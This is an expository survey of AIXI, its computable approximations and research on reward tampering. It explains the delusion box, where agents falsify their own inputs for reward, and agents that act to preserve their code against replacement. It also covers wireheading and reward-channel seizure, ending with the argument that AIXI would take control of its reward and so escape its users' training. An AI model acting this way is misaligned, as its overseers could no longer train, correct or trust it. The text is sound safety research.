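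This guarantee is of little use for building an agent, though. It says only that a program can keep revising its choice of action and that, after some unknown time, the choice will be good and stay good. The agent has to act at some point, and it cannot know whether that time has come.

A safe waiting time also cannot always be calculated. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment made of halting questions. When question $n$ comes up, one action gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 if program $n$ halts, and otherwise the environment ends with no reward. An ordinary universal mixture has a weight of 1/8, which is too little to reverse the choice. The right action has a value at least 1/8 higher than the wrong one, so an agent that stays within 1/9 of the optimum has to get every question right. If a formula gave a safe waiting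 time for this agent, one could wait that long and tell from its action whether program $n$ halts, which Turing proved no program can do for every $n$.

### AIXItl

Hutter avoids the halting problem by limiting both the length of the programs and their running time. The resulting agent, AIXItl, is computable. It lists candidate agents, lets each one learn and plan in its own way, and follows the one with the highest justified estimate of future reward, whereas AIXI lists candidate environments and plans against them.

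Each candidate program reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, which is a numerical estimate of its future reward. Without a restriction on ratings, a program that always output an enormous one would be chosen every time, so AIXItl admits only programs whose ratings provably never exceed their true expected reward.

1. Before the first cycle, the machine writes out every string up to some chosen length and checks whether it is a valid proof, in formal logic, that a particular program never overrates itself. This means that after any history, the program's rating is no higher than the expected reward from following that program, calculated with AIXI's own mixture $\xi$.
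2. The machine keeps the programs for which it found a proof and throws away any that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has not answered after $t$ steps, the machine stops it and gives it a rating of 0.
4. The machine takes the action that came with the highest rating.
5. It receives the next percept and goes back to step 3.

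The proofs about $\xi$ only need to show that an expected reward is at least a given amount. This is sometimes possible without knowing the exact value, even though nobody can compute $\xi$. For example, if rewards are never negative, a rating of 0 never overstates the expected reward.

There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and each runs for up to $t$ steps, so a cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ operations. The search for proofs takes additional time, but happens only once.

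If $l$ is 100 bits (about 12 characters of ordinary text) and $t$ is one million steps (roughly a millisecond on one ordinary processor), a cycle takes about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ operations. A machine that did $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 40 billion years, around three times the age of the universe, to choose one action.

Faster computers barely help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Over ten years, it would grow by a factor of ten billion, or 33 doublings. Even if all of that growth applied to a brute-force search like this one, it would only raise $l$ from 100 to 133 at the same running time, which is four more characters of text. A one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits, and $2^{8000}$ has more than 2,400 digits.

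AIXItl only has to match programs of at most $l$ bits that answer within $t$ steps and that have a proof, short enough for the search to find, that they never overrate themselves. This class is narrower than Hutter's description suggests, since he calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with the same limits on time and length. If a program plays some game superbly but nobody can prove anything useful about it, the only rating it can safely give itself is 0, so it loses the vote to a poor player that provably wins one game in a hundred.

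The comparison is also between ratings rather than rewards. After every history, AIXItl acts on a rating at least as high as that of any program in the class, but the program with the highest rating can change from one cycle to the next. Suppose a program correctly rates its two-step plan at 10, and AIXItl takes the first step. If the program can't justify a high rating after that step, another program with a safe rating of 1 takes over, and the plan is never finished.

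AIXItl does not belong to the class of programs it is supposed to beat. With $l = 100$, it does about $10^{30}$ times as much computing in each cycle as any of them, so losing to them would be more surprising than beating them.

### Speed priors

Another way to avoid the halting problem is to change the weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior* in 2002, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. In a simple form of the idea, a program of a given length that takes $s$ steps to print the data gets the weight

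$$\frac{2^{-\text{length}}}{s}$$

Doubling a program's running time then reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 5-bit program that takes a million steps gets less weight than a 20-bit program that takes ten.

This makes the sum computable. Together, all the programs that have not printed the data after $T$ steps weigh at most $1/T$, because the length parts of their weights add up to at most 1. One can therefore stop after $T$ steps and know how large the remaining error could be, which is impossible with Solomonoff's prior.

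It still takes a lot of computation. A program can read up to $T$ bits of its own code in $T$ steps, so the obvious method has to try up to $2^T$ programs. Getting the error below 0.01 takes $T = 100$, which means up to $2^{100}$ programs, as in the AIXItl example. Long histories need more precision because any particular one has a tiny weight.

The speed prior also assumes, unlike AIXI, that the world is quick to compute. If the true environment takes a trillion steps to produce the data, it loses as much weight as if its program were 40 bits longer. That assumption may be reasonable for a simulated game, but it's hard to say whether it is for physics.

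### The Monte Carlo approximation

Veness and colleagues stopped trying to consider all programs and built an agent that ran on a workstation. They described it as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It keeps the form of AIXI's equation, including the preference for simple hypotheses, but replaces the two parts that require the most computation.

For learning, they replaced programs with *prediction suffix trees*. Such a tree uses the last few bits of the history to give a probability for the next bit, and the number of bits it uses can depend on their values. For instance, it might predict a 0 whenever the last bit was a 1, but use the bit before as well if the last one was a 0. Even if trees can use at most the last five bits, there are 458,330 ways to choose which bits to use. An existing algorithm, context tree weighting, adds up the predictions of all these trees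 exactly, giving more weight to smaller ones, in time proportional to the maximum number of bits they can use. It doesn't have to list the trees separately because large trees consist of smaller ones.

The trade-off is a very short memory. In the Pac-Man test described below, each cycle takes up 26 bits and the trees use about the last 96 bits, which is less than four cycles. If a door opened only because the agent had pressed a switch a hundred steps earlier, no tree in the class could represent the connection.

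The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of running the full search. It uses its model to generate a few hundred or a few thousand imagined futures. In these it mostly tries actions that have turned out well so far, but occasionally tries the others. It then takes the action with the best average result. With enough samples, the averages converge to the values that the full search would give.

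The agent learned each of eight small problems from scratch, knowing none of the rules, and then played 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The table shows the experience and search time it needed to get close to the best possible score. The last column shows the score of a simpler planner, which used the same model and number of samples but compared only first actions and chose later moves at random.

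| Task | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
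| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the agent worked out how to exploit an opponent that plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until it loses to rock, and then play paper. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, and takes an average of three rounds to lose to rock. Paper is then certain to win the next round, so the strategy gains an average of one point every four rounds, or 0.25 per round, which is what the agent scored.

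The extended tiger problem needs a longer plan. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner scored −0.97, about what it would get by listening forever for a reward of −1 each time. In most of the other tasks the two planners did equally well. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest choice of tests, in which a good model mattered more than looking several steps ahead.

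The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

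These results were encouraging at the time, though the problems were small even then. It is less clear what we can learn about AIXI from them, because the agent lacks some of the properties that make AIXI interesting. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward. The Monte Carlo agent looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is too few for most information to be useful. Veness and colleagues therefore made it act at random during training, almost all the time at first and less as training went on. Their argument that the agent approaches the best possible average reward applies only to environments that have fixed rules depending on the recent past and never let the agent make an irreversible mistake, which excludes every environment with a heaven and a hell.

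Later work has also tried to shrink the problem by compressing the history into a small number of states and then using standard methods on those. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Hutter showed in 2014 that any environment allows a compression that preserves a nearly optimal policy. His result does not include a way for an agent to learn the compression, and the results about learning one do not cover how to act.

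### Predicting reward without a model

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, describes an agent, AIQI, that chooses actions without planning or predicting percepts. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action now and then continues to act as usual. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fixed chance of taking a random one. Self-AIXI, an earlier agent, also chose actions by estimating their value, but it used a model of the environment to do so.

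The agent learns the correct totals only after a delay. If $H$ is 3, the total for step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, so when the agent has to act at step 10, the latest total it knows is the one for step 7. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in rotation. With three of them, one handles steps 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on, and the totals for its earlier steps are complete each time it is used.

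AIQI greatly reduces the computation needed for planning. In the 4-by-4 grid task, with a horizon of 12 steps, the full search would cover $8^{12}$ sequences, or about 69 billion. AIQI rounds the totals to 13 levels and needs the probability of each level for each of four actions, or 52 probabilities.

AIQI does without the search tree, but learning still requires its ideal version to weigh an enormous class of predictors, and the optimality proof requires that class to include the correct one. The correct prediction depends on what AIQI will do later, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee handle this circularity with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that no ordinary program can replace. The theoretical agent is therefore no easier to build than AIXI.

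Kim and Lee also tested a practical version of AIQI, with context tree weighting as the predictor, against the Monte Carlo agent on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. For the same amount of computing time, AIQI earned more reward on all three. The set-up somewhat favoured AIQI because, to keep running times manageable, Kim and Lee stopped the Monte Carlo agent after 10,000 steps, against 100,000 for AIQI, and cut its samples in the grid task from 500 to 40. They note that the Monte Carlo agent can reach the best possible scores with orders of magnitude more computing. Roughly speaking, AIQI substitutes experience for computation, which suits a simulated card game, where extra rounds are easy to run, but not a task in which each mistake breaks a robot.

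Dropping the model can also leave an agent with mistakes that more experience does not correct. Suppose an agent has to learn from a record of someone else's behaviour. In each episode, pressing button 1 every time gives a reward of 1 at the end. Starting with button 1 but later pressing another button gives 0, and starting with a different button gives 0.2. The person in the record often started with button 1 but finished the sequence only one time in ten, so starting with button 1 brought an average reward of 0.1. AIQI therefore learns that it is the worse choice. An agent with a model of the environment can work out that it could finish the sequence itself and get 1. Kim and Lee prove with an example of this kind that AIQI can fail permanently in situations where AIXI would come to act optimally.

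### Whether only computation is missing

Hutter suggested that AIXI may overcome "all (except computational) problems" of earlier learning algorithms. The idea is that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but would not help anyone build a self-driving car, because nobody has defined driving precisely enough for a computer to start on it. AIXI is meant to supply the definition. Once someone has fixed the rewards, the horizon and the universal machine, the equation determines the best action, apart from ties, and only the calculation remains.

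The suggestion is false if taken literally, because the choice of prior and the limits of exploration are not computational problems. Even if AIXI had enough halting oracles to find its exact action at once, it would still follow the dogma under a dogmatic prior, and it would still stop exploring too early in some environments under an ordinary prior. Exact computation would only make it follow these policies more faithfully.

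The word "computational" also covers very different problems here. A large enough computer could finish solving chess, but no computer could finish computing AIXI, and Leike and Hutter's best alternative is a series of guesses with no set end. Any real agent has to leave things out, and AIXI's equation, which ranks only actions, gives no reason to choose short suffix trees over some other class of models, or 500 samples over a longer horizon. AIXItl is the one attempt here to handle the limits by a general principle, and it does so by searching every program within set limits on length and running time. Most of the work of designing an intelligent machine arguably lies in deciding what to leave out, which the suggestion sets aside.

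Veness and colleagues more modestly compare AIXI to the minimax rule in games, which defines perfect play but isn't a practical way to find it. Chess programs grew out of that rule by searching a few moves deep and estimating the rest, and the Monte Carlo agent grew out of AIXI in much the same way. This comparison seems about right as a description of how AIXI's definition is useful.

AIXI's definition also ignores the time needed to choose an action. In the extended tiger problem, the environment waited while the agent searched for 12.6 seconds before each action. AIXI's equation likewise assumes that the environment waits after every percept until the calculation finishes, however long that takes, so it doesn't account for the trade-off between deciding well and deciding quickly.

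## When AIXI would give up information for reward

AIXI's equation adds up only rewards. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI rational in the sense that it tries to maximise its long-term reward. An agent can be rational in this sense without valuing knowledge, so it could have good reason to switch off its camera, or to feed itself false pictures, if that brought more reward than accurate images would.

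### What an observation is worth

Observations help AIXI rule out environment programs and fit its later actions to what it has seen. They raise its expected total reward only if they change some later action.

Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the left one gives the reward. Pulling the left lever then has an expected reward of 0.6. If a signal first shows which lever gives the reward, the agent always gets 1, so the signal is worth 0.4. A signal that showed the colour of a distant star would be worth nothing, because the agent would pull the left lever whatever the colour was.

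In general, let $P(o)$ be the probability of observation $o$, and let $R(a,o)$ be the reward the agent expects from action $a$ once it has seen $o$. The value of seeing $o$ before acting is

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a R(a,o)\;-\;\max_a \sum_o P(o)\,R(a,o)$$

This is never negative, because the agent can always do what it would have done without looking. It is zero if the same action is best after every observation.

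AIXI therefore has no reason to refuse an observation that doesn't reduce its reward. It usually has a slight reason to accept one, because infinitely many programs fit its history and the observation will nearly always turn out to be useful in at least one of them. But that reason can be so slight that a very small reward outweighs it.

Rewards carry information too. In the box with two buttons, an agent that could not see the lamp would still know from its rewards whether it was lit. If pressing the left button gives 5, the press has switched the lamp off, and if it gives 0, the press has switched the lamp on. So an agent that gives up its observations still learns something about the world as long as its rewards depend on what happens there.

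### A camera that costs a tenth of the reward

Suppose a robot's camera uses power that could otherwise earn reward. The robot gets 0.9 per step with the camera on and 1 with it off. At each step, there is a 1 per cent chance of a hazard. If the camera is on, the robot sees the hazard and steps aside. Otherwise, the hazard strikes before the robot receives that step's reward and permanently ends all reward.

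The robot chooses once, at the start. Over $n$ steps, keeping the camera on brings $0.9n$. A blind robot has a probability of $0.99^k$ of surviving to collect its $k$th payment, so it can expect

$$0.99+0.99^2+\cdots+0.99^n = 99\,(1-0.99^n)$$

| Steps | Camera on | Camera off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.47 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 18.03 |
| 21 | 18.9 | 18.84 |
| 100 | 90 | 62.8 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 99.0 |

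Blindness gives the robot a higher expected total reward over 20 steps, but a lower one over 21. A blind robot's expected total reward is at most 99, however long the horizon.

The camera is worth having only because the robot can step out of the hazard's way. If it could not, the camera would reduce the reward by a tenth and prevent no harm, so the robot would do better without it at every horizon. The robot would also do better without the camera if the reward always dipped slightly one step before the hazard struck, since it could use the dip as its warning.

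AIXI would have to estimate the risk from experience, and the choice is sensitive to the estimate. Over 100 steps, the robot does better blind if the risk is below about 0.2 per cent per step.

The answer changes if the robot can switch the camera on and off at any step. Going blind for one step gains a tenth of a unit of reward but risks all later reward, so it is worthwhile only when the robot expects less than 9 units from the steps that follow. With a fixed life of 100 steps, the best policy is to keep the camera on for 90 steps and off for the last ten, for an expected total of 90.47 units.

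The horizon might also move forward with the robot. A robot that always looks ten steps ahead treats every step as the first of its last ten, so it never turns the camera on, and its expected total reward over 100 steps is only 62.8. A robot that looks 11 steps ahead always plans to turn the camera off on the next step, but it postpones this each time and so never turns it off.

### The delusion box

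In the camera example, the extra reward comes from saving power. An agent might also get more reward by tampering with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau examined this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using an imaginary device they called the delusion box.

The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the world and a small program for the box. The box applies the program to the world's output, and the agent receives the result. The initial program passes everything through unchanged. The world has no access to the program, and the agent does not know in advance that the box exists. To AIXI, the world and the box together are just another computable environment.

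To compare different kinds of agent, Ring and Orseau replaced the reward in AIXI's equation with a *utility function*, a rule that gives a number to any history. They considered four such agents:

| Agent | What it counts as utility | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | all steps up to a fixed distance ahead |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | each step counts half as much as the one before |
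| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation that it predicts correctly | all steps up to a fixed distance ahead |
| Knowledge-seeking | more utility the less weight is left on environments that fit the history | one step, a fixed distance ahead |

AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with the universal prior.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to turn every reward into 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let $r$ be the average reward it can get honestly if there is one. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, since it brings 1 if the box exists. If the agent behaves honestly, it gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

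$$P > P\,r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest behaviour brings a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box once it is more than 67 per cent sure that the box exists. This threshold rises to 91 per cent if honest behaviour brings 0.9 per step, and falls to 50 per cent if it brings nothing.

These figures are upper limits, because the derivation assumes that honest behaviour would bring the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. An agent with a long horizon will usually try the box much earlier. Suppose honest behaviour brings 0.5 per step whether or not there is a box, the agent has 100 steps left, and it loses only one step's reward if an attempt fails. The agent would then get 50 by behaving honestly, 100 if the attempt works and 49.5 if it fails. The attempt is worth making once the agent gives the box a probability of about 1 per cent.

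In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) ran a simple version of this experiment with a small computable relative of AIXI. The agent lived on a grid where one tile dispensed rewards of 100. Another tile changed the agent's sensors so that every later percept showed a reward of about $10^{16}$. The agent searched for the dispenser as normal until the other tile came within its six-step planning horizon, then went straight to that tile. After that, every action brought the same reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

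The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself whatever would count as success. Suppose its goal is to see a finished wall. Building the wall takes ten steps, while the shortest series of false pictures that meets the goal takes three. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so faking is worth $2^{-3}$ if there is a box, and building is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore prefers faking when the probability of a box is above $2^{-7}$ (about 0.8 per cent). If faking took as long as building, the threshold would be 1, and the agent would have no reason to use the box.

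The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show the same thing forever, and after that it makes no mistakes. It is likely to discover this option early. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight, so learning a world whose initial weight is $2^{-1000}$ can take about 1,000 mistakes. But the agent can use the box once it believes the box exists, even if it doesn't know exactly which world it is in. The worlds with a box together have more weight than the true world alone. If their combined weight were $2^{-50}$, about 50 mistakes would be enough.

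### Which agents have to blind themselves

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents compute their scores directly from their observations, so they cannot fake a high score without replacing what they see. While the box shows a finished wall, the agent cannot see the unfinished one. The goal-seeking agent needs to replace its observations only until it reaches its goal, but the prediction-seeking agent has to keep replacing them.

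The reward-seeking agent values only the reward, which is one number in each percept. It can have the box set that number to 1 and pass on the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and still receives information from the world. Overwriting the reward destroys the information in the original reward, but the agent can avoid this loss by having the box copy the original reward into the observation, if there is room.

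If the box gives a reward of 1 forever and nothing in the world can stop it, no observation can improve any later action, so the value of information is zero. Even if the agent could still see the world, it would be indifferent between watching it and watching a blank screen, and it would choose the screen if that gave slightly more reward.

### When the world can change the agent's code

The agents so far are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's code inside the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. A device outside the world still runs the code, infinitely fast. Each action now includes a new version of the code as well as a program for the box, and each percept shows the agent its current code.

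For comparison, they defined a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It values information about threats to its code. The delusion box provides no such information, so the agent normally has no use for it, unless the world will alter the agent's code if it doesn't use the box. The survival agent can also stop exploring too early, for much the same reason as AIXI. If it believes that an action may delete its code even for a single step, it may never try that action again.

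Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box acts exactly like the survival agent under the following conditions:

- The agent already knows the true environment and acts optimally in it.
- Its code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0.
- The observation has room for everything the world sends out, including the honest reward.
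- Both agents look equally far ahead.

As long as its code is intact, the optimal reward-seeking agent has the box give it a reward of 1. After the simpleton has replaced the agent, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1. Since both agents maximise the same quantity over the same period, they have the same optimal policy.

The camera is worth having again because the agent's reward now depends on whether it notices threats. The box also removes the trade-off in the earlier example. The agent can keep the camera on, step aside from every hazard and still get a reward of 1 per step, which comes to 100 over 100 steps, compared with at most 90.47 without the box.

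The agent's reason to protect its code depends largely on the assumption about the simpleton. The original agent judges the future by the rewards that will arrive, even if different code is running by then. If the replacement code left the box set to 1, those rewards would keep arriving, and the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The argument for an optimal agent under the listed conditions is short and convincing. They then say it is reasonable to assume that an agent that has to learn its environment will behave similarly, and eventually identically. This is the weakest step, because an AIXI that had stopped exploring too early, as Orseau's earlier result allows, might never find the box. The paper deals with this by assuming that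 the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires.

The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it also needs to survive but cannot watch for threats without seeing things that it fails to predict. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which its replacement would pass the world's output through unchanged and so make many wrong predictions. If watching the world meant getting one prediction in ten wrong, and blindness carried a 1 per cent risk per step, the agent would make the same choice as the robot, choosing blindness if its future were 20 steps long but not if it were 21.

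What the goal-seeking agent does depends on its goal. It might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue the goal without the box, unless that is dangerous enough to make the box more attractive.

### An agent that seeks knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility by ruling out environments. Suppose four equally likely worlds remain, which differ in whether a red or a blue ball lies behind each of two doors. Opening one door leaves two worlds, and then opening the other leaves one. If the agent instead programs the delusion box to show a red ball, all four worlds predict that picture, so the agent rules out none of them. More generally, the agent can't use its own false pictures to distinguish between worlds that contain a box, so the total weight of the remaining worlds never falls below the weight of all worlds with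 a box. To reduce it further, the agent has to look at the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently.

Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs. This is true only if the agent has unlimited computing power. An agent with an ordinary computer might program the box to show digits it could not predict, from some long calculation, and mistake them for information from outside.

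The knowledge-seeking agent still has a reason to preserve its code, because as a simpleton it would stop looking for anything new. But it does not become a survival agent. Intact code guarantees the reward-seeking agent a reward of 1 through the box, while a knowledge-seeking agent with intact code still has to find something it doesn't know. Ring and Orseau expect it to be somewhat timid, and suggest that it may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence.

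Orseau thought that seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial aim that an agent cannot fake. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes another, in which the agent defines its utility over its model of the world instead of its inputs. An agent that wanted a finished wall would then use its history to work out whether the wall existed. It would have no reason to show itself a false picture, because it would know from its model that the picture was false. Hibbard compares this with a person who avoids an addictive drug because they foresee that it would make them stop caring about their health and family.

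Hibbard accepts that this proposal needs an accurate model. An agent without one would fail in simpler ways, for example by using a dangerous object for the wrong purpose. The goal-seeking agent in the table uses the box because Ring and Orseau defined its goal purely in terms of observations. Their argument therefore applies to agents that score their inputs, including AIXI, but not to every agent with a goal.

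### Noise and knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that has no teacher to set its tasks and aims only to explore its world completely. It therefore avoids the conflict between exploring and using what it knows, which causes AIXI's failure to explore. The paper proves that, for certain horizons, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal by its own measure of utility.

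The proof covers only deterministic worlds. In a world with chance, this first version of the agent mistakes noise for information, even without a delusion box. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion.

An agent that seeks unpredictable percepts can end up choosing ones that teach it nothing. Suppose it has two coins. It knows that one is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, which it thinks equally likely. The first toss of each coin is equally unpredictable, but the agent learns something only from tossing the trick coin. After that toss, it can predict the trick coin completely, so it will keep tossing the fair coin, which stays unpredictable.

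The repair is to score the change in the agent's beliefs. The *entropy* of a set of beliefs measures how uncertain they are, and is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities. The utility of a percept $e$ is the amount by which it reduces the entropy of the weights $w$ on the environments:

$$\text{Ent}(w) - \text{Ent}(w \mid e)$$

The first toss of the trick coin is worth 1 bit, and later tosses are worth nothing. The fair coin is never worth anything, because tossing it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

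*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) shows that a knowledge-seeking agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI generally does not.

Aslanides tested both kinds of agent on a 10-by-10 grid. When a tile next to the starting point produced random percepts, two agents that sought unpredictability, called Square and Shannon, stopped exploring to watch it. The agent that scored its change in beliefs ignored the tile and explored normally.

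Without the noisy tile, the results depended on what the agents took for granted. The grid had one reward dispenser, which paid out 75 per cent of the time. The table gives the average share of the grid that each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs:

| Agent | Knows there is exactly one dispenser | Treats every tile as a separate question |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change in beliefs | 77% | 99% |
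| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

In the middle column, an agent that found the dispenser had nothing left to learn. The agent that scored its change in beliefs then wandered at random, because no action had any value to it. The Square and Shannon agents stayed on the dispenser because it was the only unpredictable thing left in the grid.

By doing so they also collected more reward than the reward-seeking Bayesian agent. Aslanides had expected that agent to do at least as well as any other with the same beliefs, and suspected a bug but didn't find one. The result remained unexplained, so it probably deserves little weight.

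### Whether seeking knowledge is safe or useful

Ring and Orseau say that the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as designed, meaning that it does seek knowledge. This is a modest standard, because the design includes no task that anyone wants done. Once the agent has learned everything it can, it walks randomly on the grid. Until then, it values facts only by how much they reduce its uncertainty. If dropping a vase would teach it as much as reading a medical textbook, it has no preference between them, even if the vase belongs to someone else.

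This agent's caution about traps is also limited. It avoids traps because they cut off its supply of information, so an experiment that is disastrous for everyone else doesn't count as a trap if it leaves the agent intact and better informed. The agent can avoid only those traps that its beliefs give it some reason to expect.

Some agents, including BayesExp and Inq, explore like knowledge-seekers but ultimately seek reward. As mentioned earlier, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such agents end up destroyed or incapacitated. Roughly, everything that could happen to such an agent either happens eventually or becomes impossible for it to bring about. They count an agent as incapacitated if it can no longer do anything that would destroy it, because an agent in the real world would have to lose most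 of its abilities to reach that state.

The general theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever, which a working delusion box would do. Cohen and colleagues note that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption, so the box would not save them. The theorem concerns agents whose final goal is reward, so it does not settle what happens to a pure knowledge-seeker, but it does show that curiosity alone does not protect an agent. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, advises leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted party.

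## Whether AIXI would seize and guard its reward channel

For example, an agent might translate letters while a person presses a button whenever a translation is good. Each press sends a reward of 1 down a wire to the agent, and a step without a press gives a reward of 0. The button, the wire and anything else between the person and the agent make up the agent's reward channel. Unlike the agents with a delusion box, which had a ready-made way to alter their own inputs, this agent has only ordinary objects to work with, and the person would object if it took the button away.

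### Two explanations of the same rewards

After the agent has translated a thousand letters, at least two explanations fit its history. One is that reward follows good translations, and the other is that reward follows the signal in the wire, whatever causes it. The person has pressed the button after every good translation and at no other time, so both explanations predict every past reward, and the history has not changed their relative weight.

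The agent can test whether reward follows good work or the button's signal by handing in a page of nonsense and dropping a book on the button. It should get 0 if reward follows good work and 1 if reward follows the signal. It will get 1, because the wire carries the signal no matter what pressed the button. This result rules out the good-work explanation.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI safety researcher describes a version without a fallible judge. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives it as reward. The reward might depend on the number on the box or the number the camera records, and the agent can test which by holding a piece of paper with a different number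 in front of the lens. The box is right by assumption, so nobody chose a bad goal. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have avoided the problem.

Reward could also be explained as the number at other points on the same route, such as in the cable or in a memory cell. A test can rule out an explanation that places the source of reward further from the agent, but no test can rule out the explanation that reward is whatever arrives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". A large reward is a message that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may decide that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the message.

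Whether the test is worth making depends on the prior and the horizon. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.6 per step and the agent has $n$ steps left. Let the shortest program for the signal explanation be $d$ bits longer than the one for good work, so that it has $2^{-d}$ times the weight. A failed test costs one step's reward, or 0.6. A successful one lets the agent collect 1 instead of 0.6 at every step, a gain of $0.4n$. The agent should make the test when

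$$2^{-d}\times 0.4\,n > 0.6, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > 1.5\times 2^{d}$$

A horizon of 49 steps is enough when the difference is 5 bits. A difference of 10 bits requires about 1,500 steps, and one of 30 bits requires about 1.6 billion.

An accident can also distinguish the two explanations without AIXI having to do anything. If the person once leans on the button after a bad translation, the signal explanation predicts the reward and the simple good-work explanation does not. The good-work explanation can then fit the evidence only if it is made longer to allow for mistakes.

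Researchers call this sort of tampering *wireheading*. The word comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which, as Hibbard recounts, rats pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their own brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the word for an agent that manipulates the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. It treats wireheading as one kind of *reward hacking*, the broader term for exploiting flaws in a reward scheme, but notes that while a badly chosen reward needs a better specification, preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

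*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Hutter co-wrote, divides the possibilities further. An agent can rewrite the program that computes its reward, or falsify the program's inputs, for example by dropping a book on the button. If the program learns what to reward from people's feedback, the agent can also corrupt that feedback.

### Early versions of the worry

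Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had argued earlier than Ring and Orseau that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Its users could then no longer train it through that channel, because it could get its reward without pleasing them.

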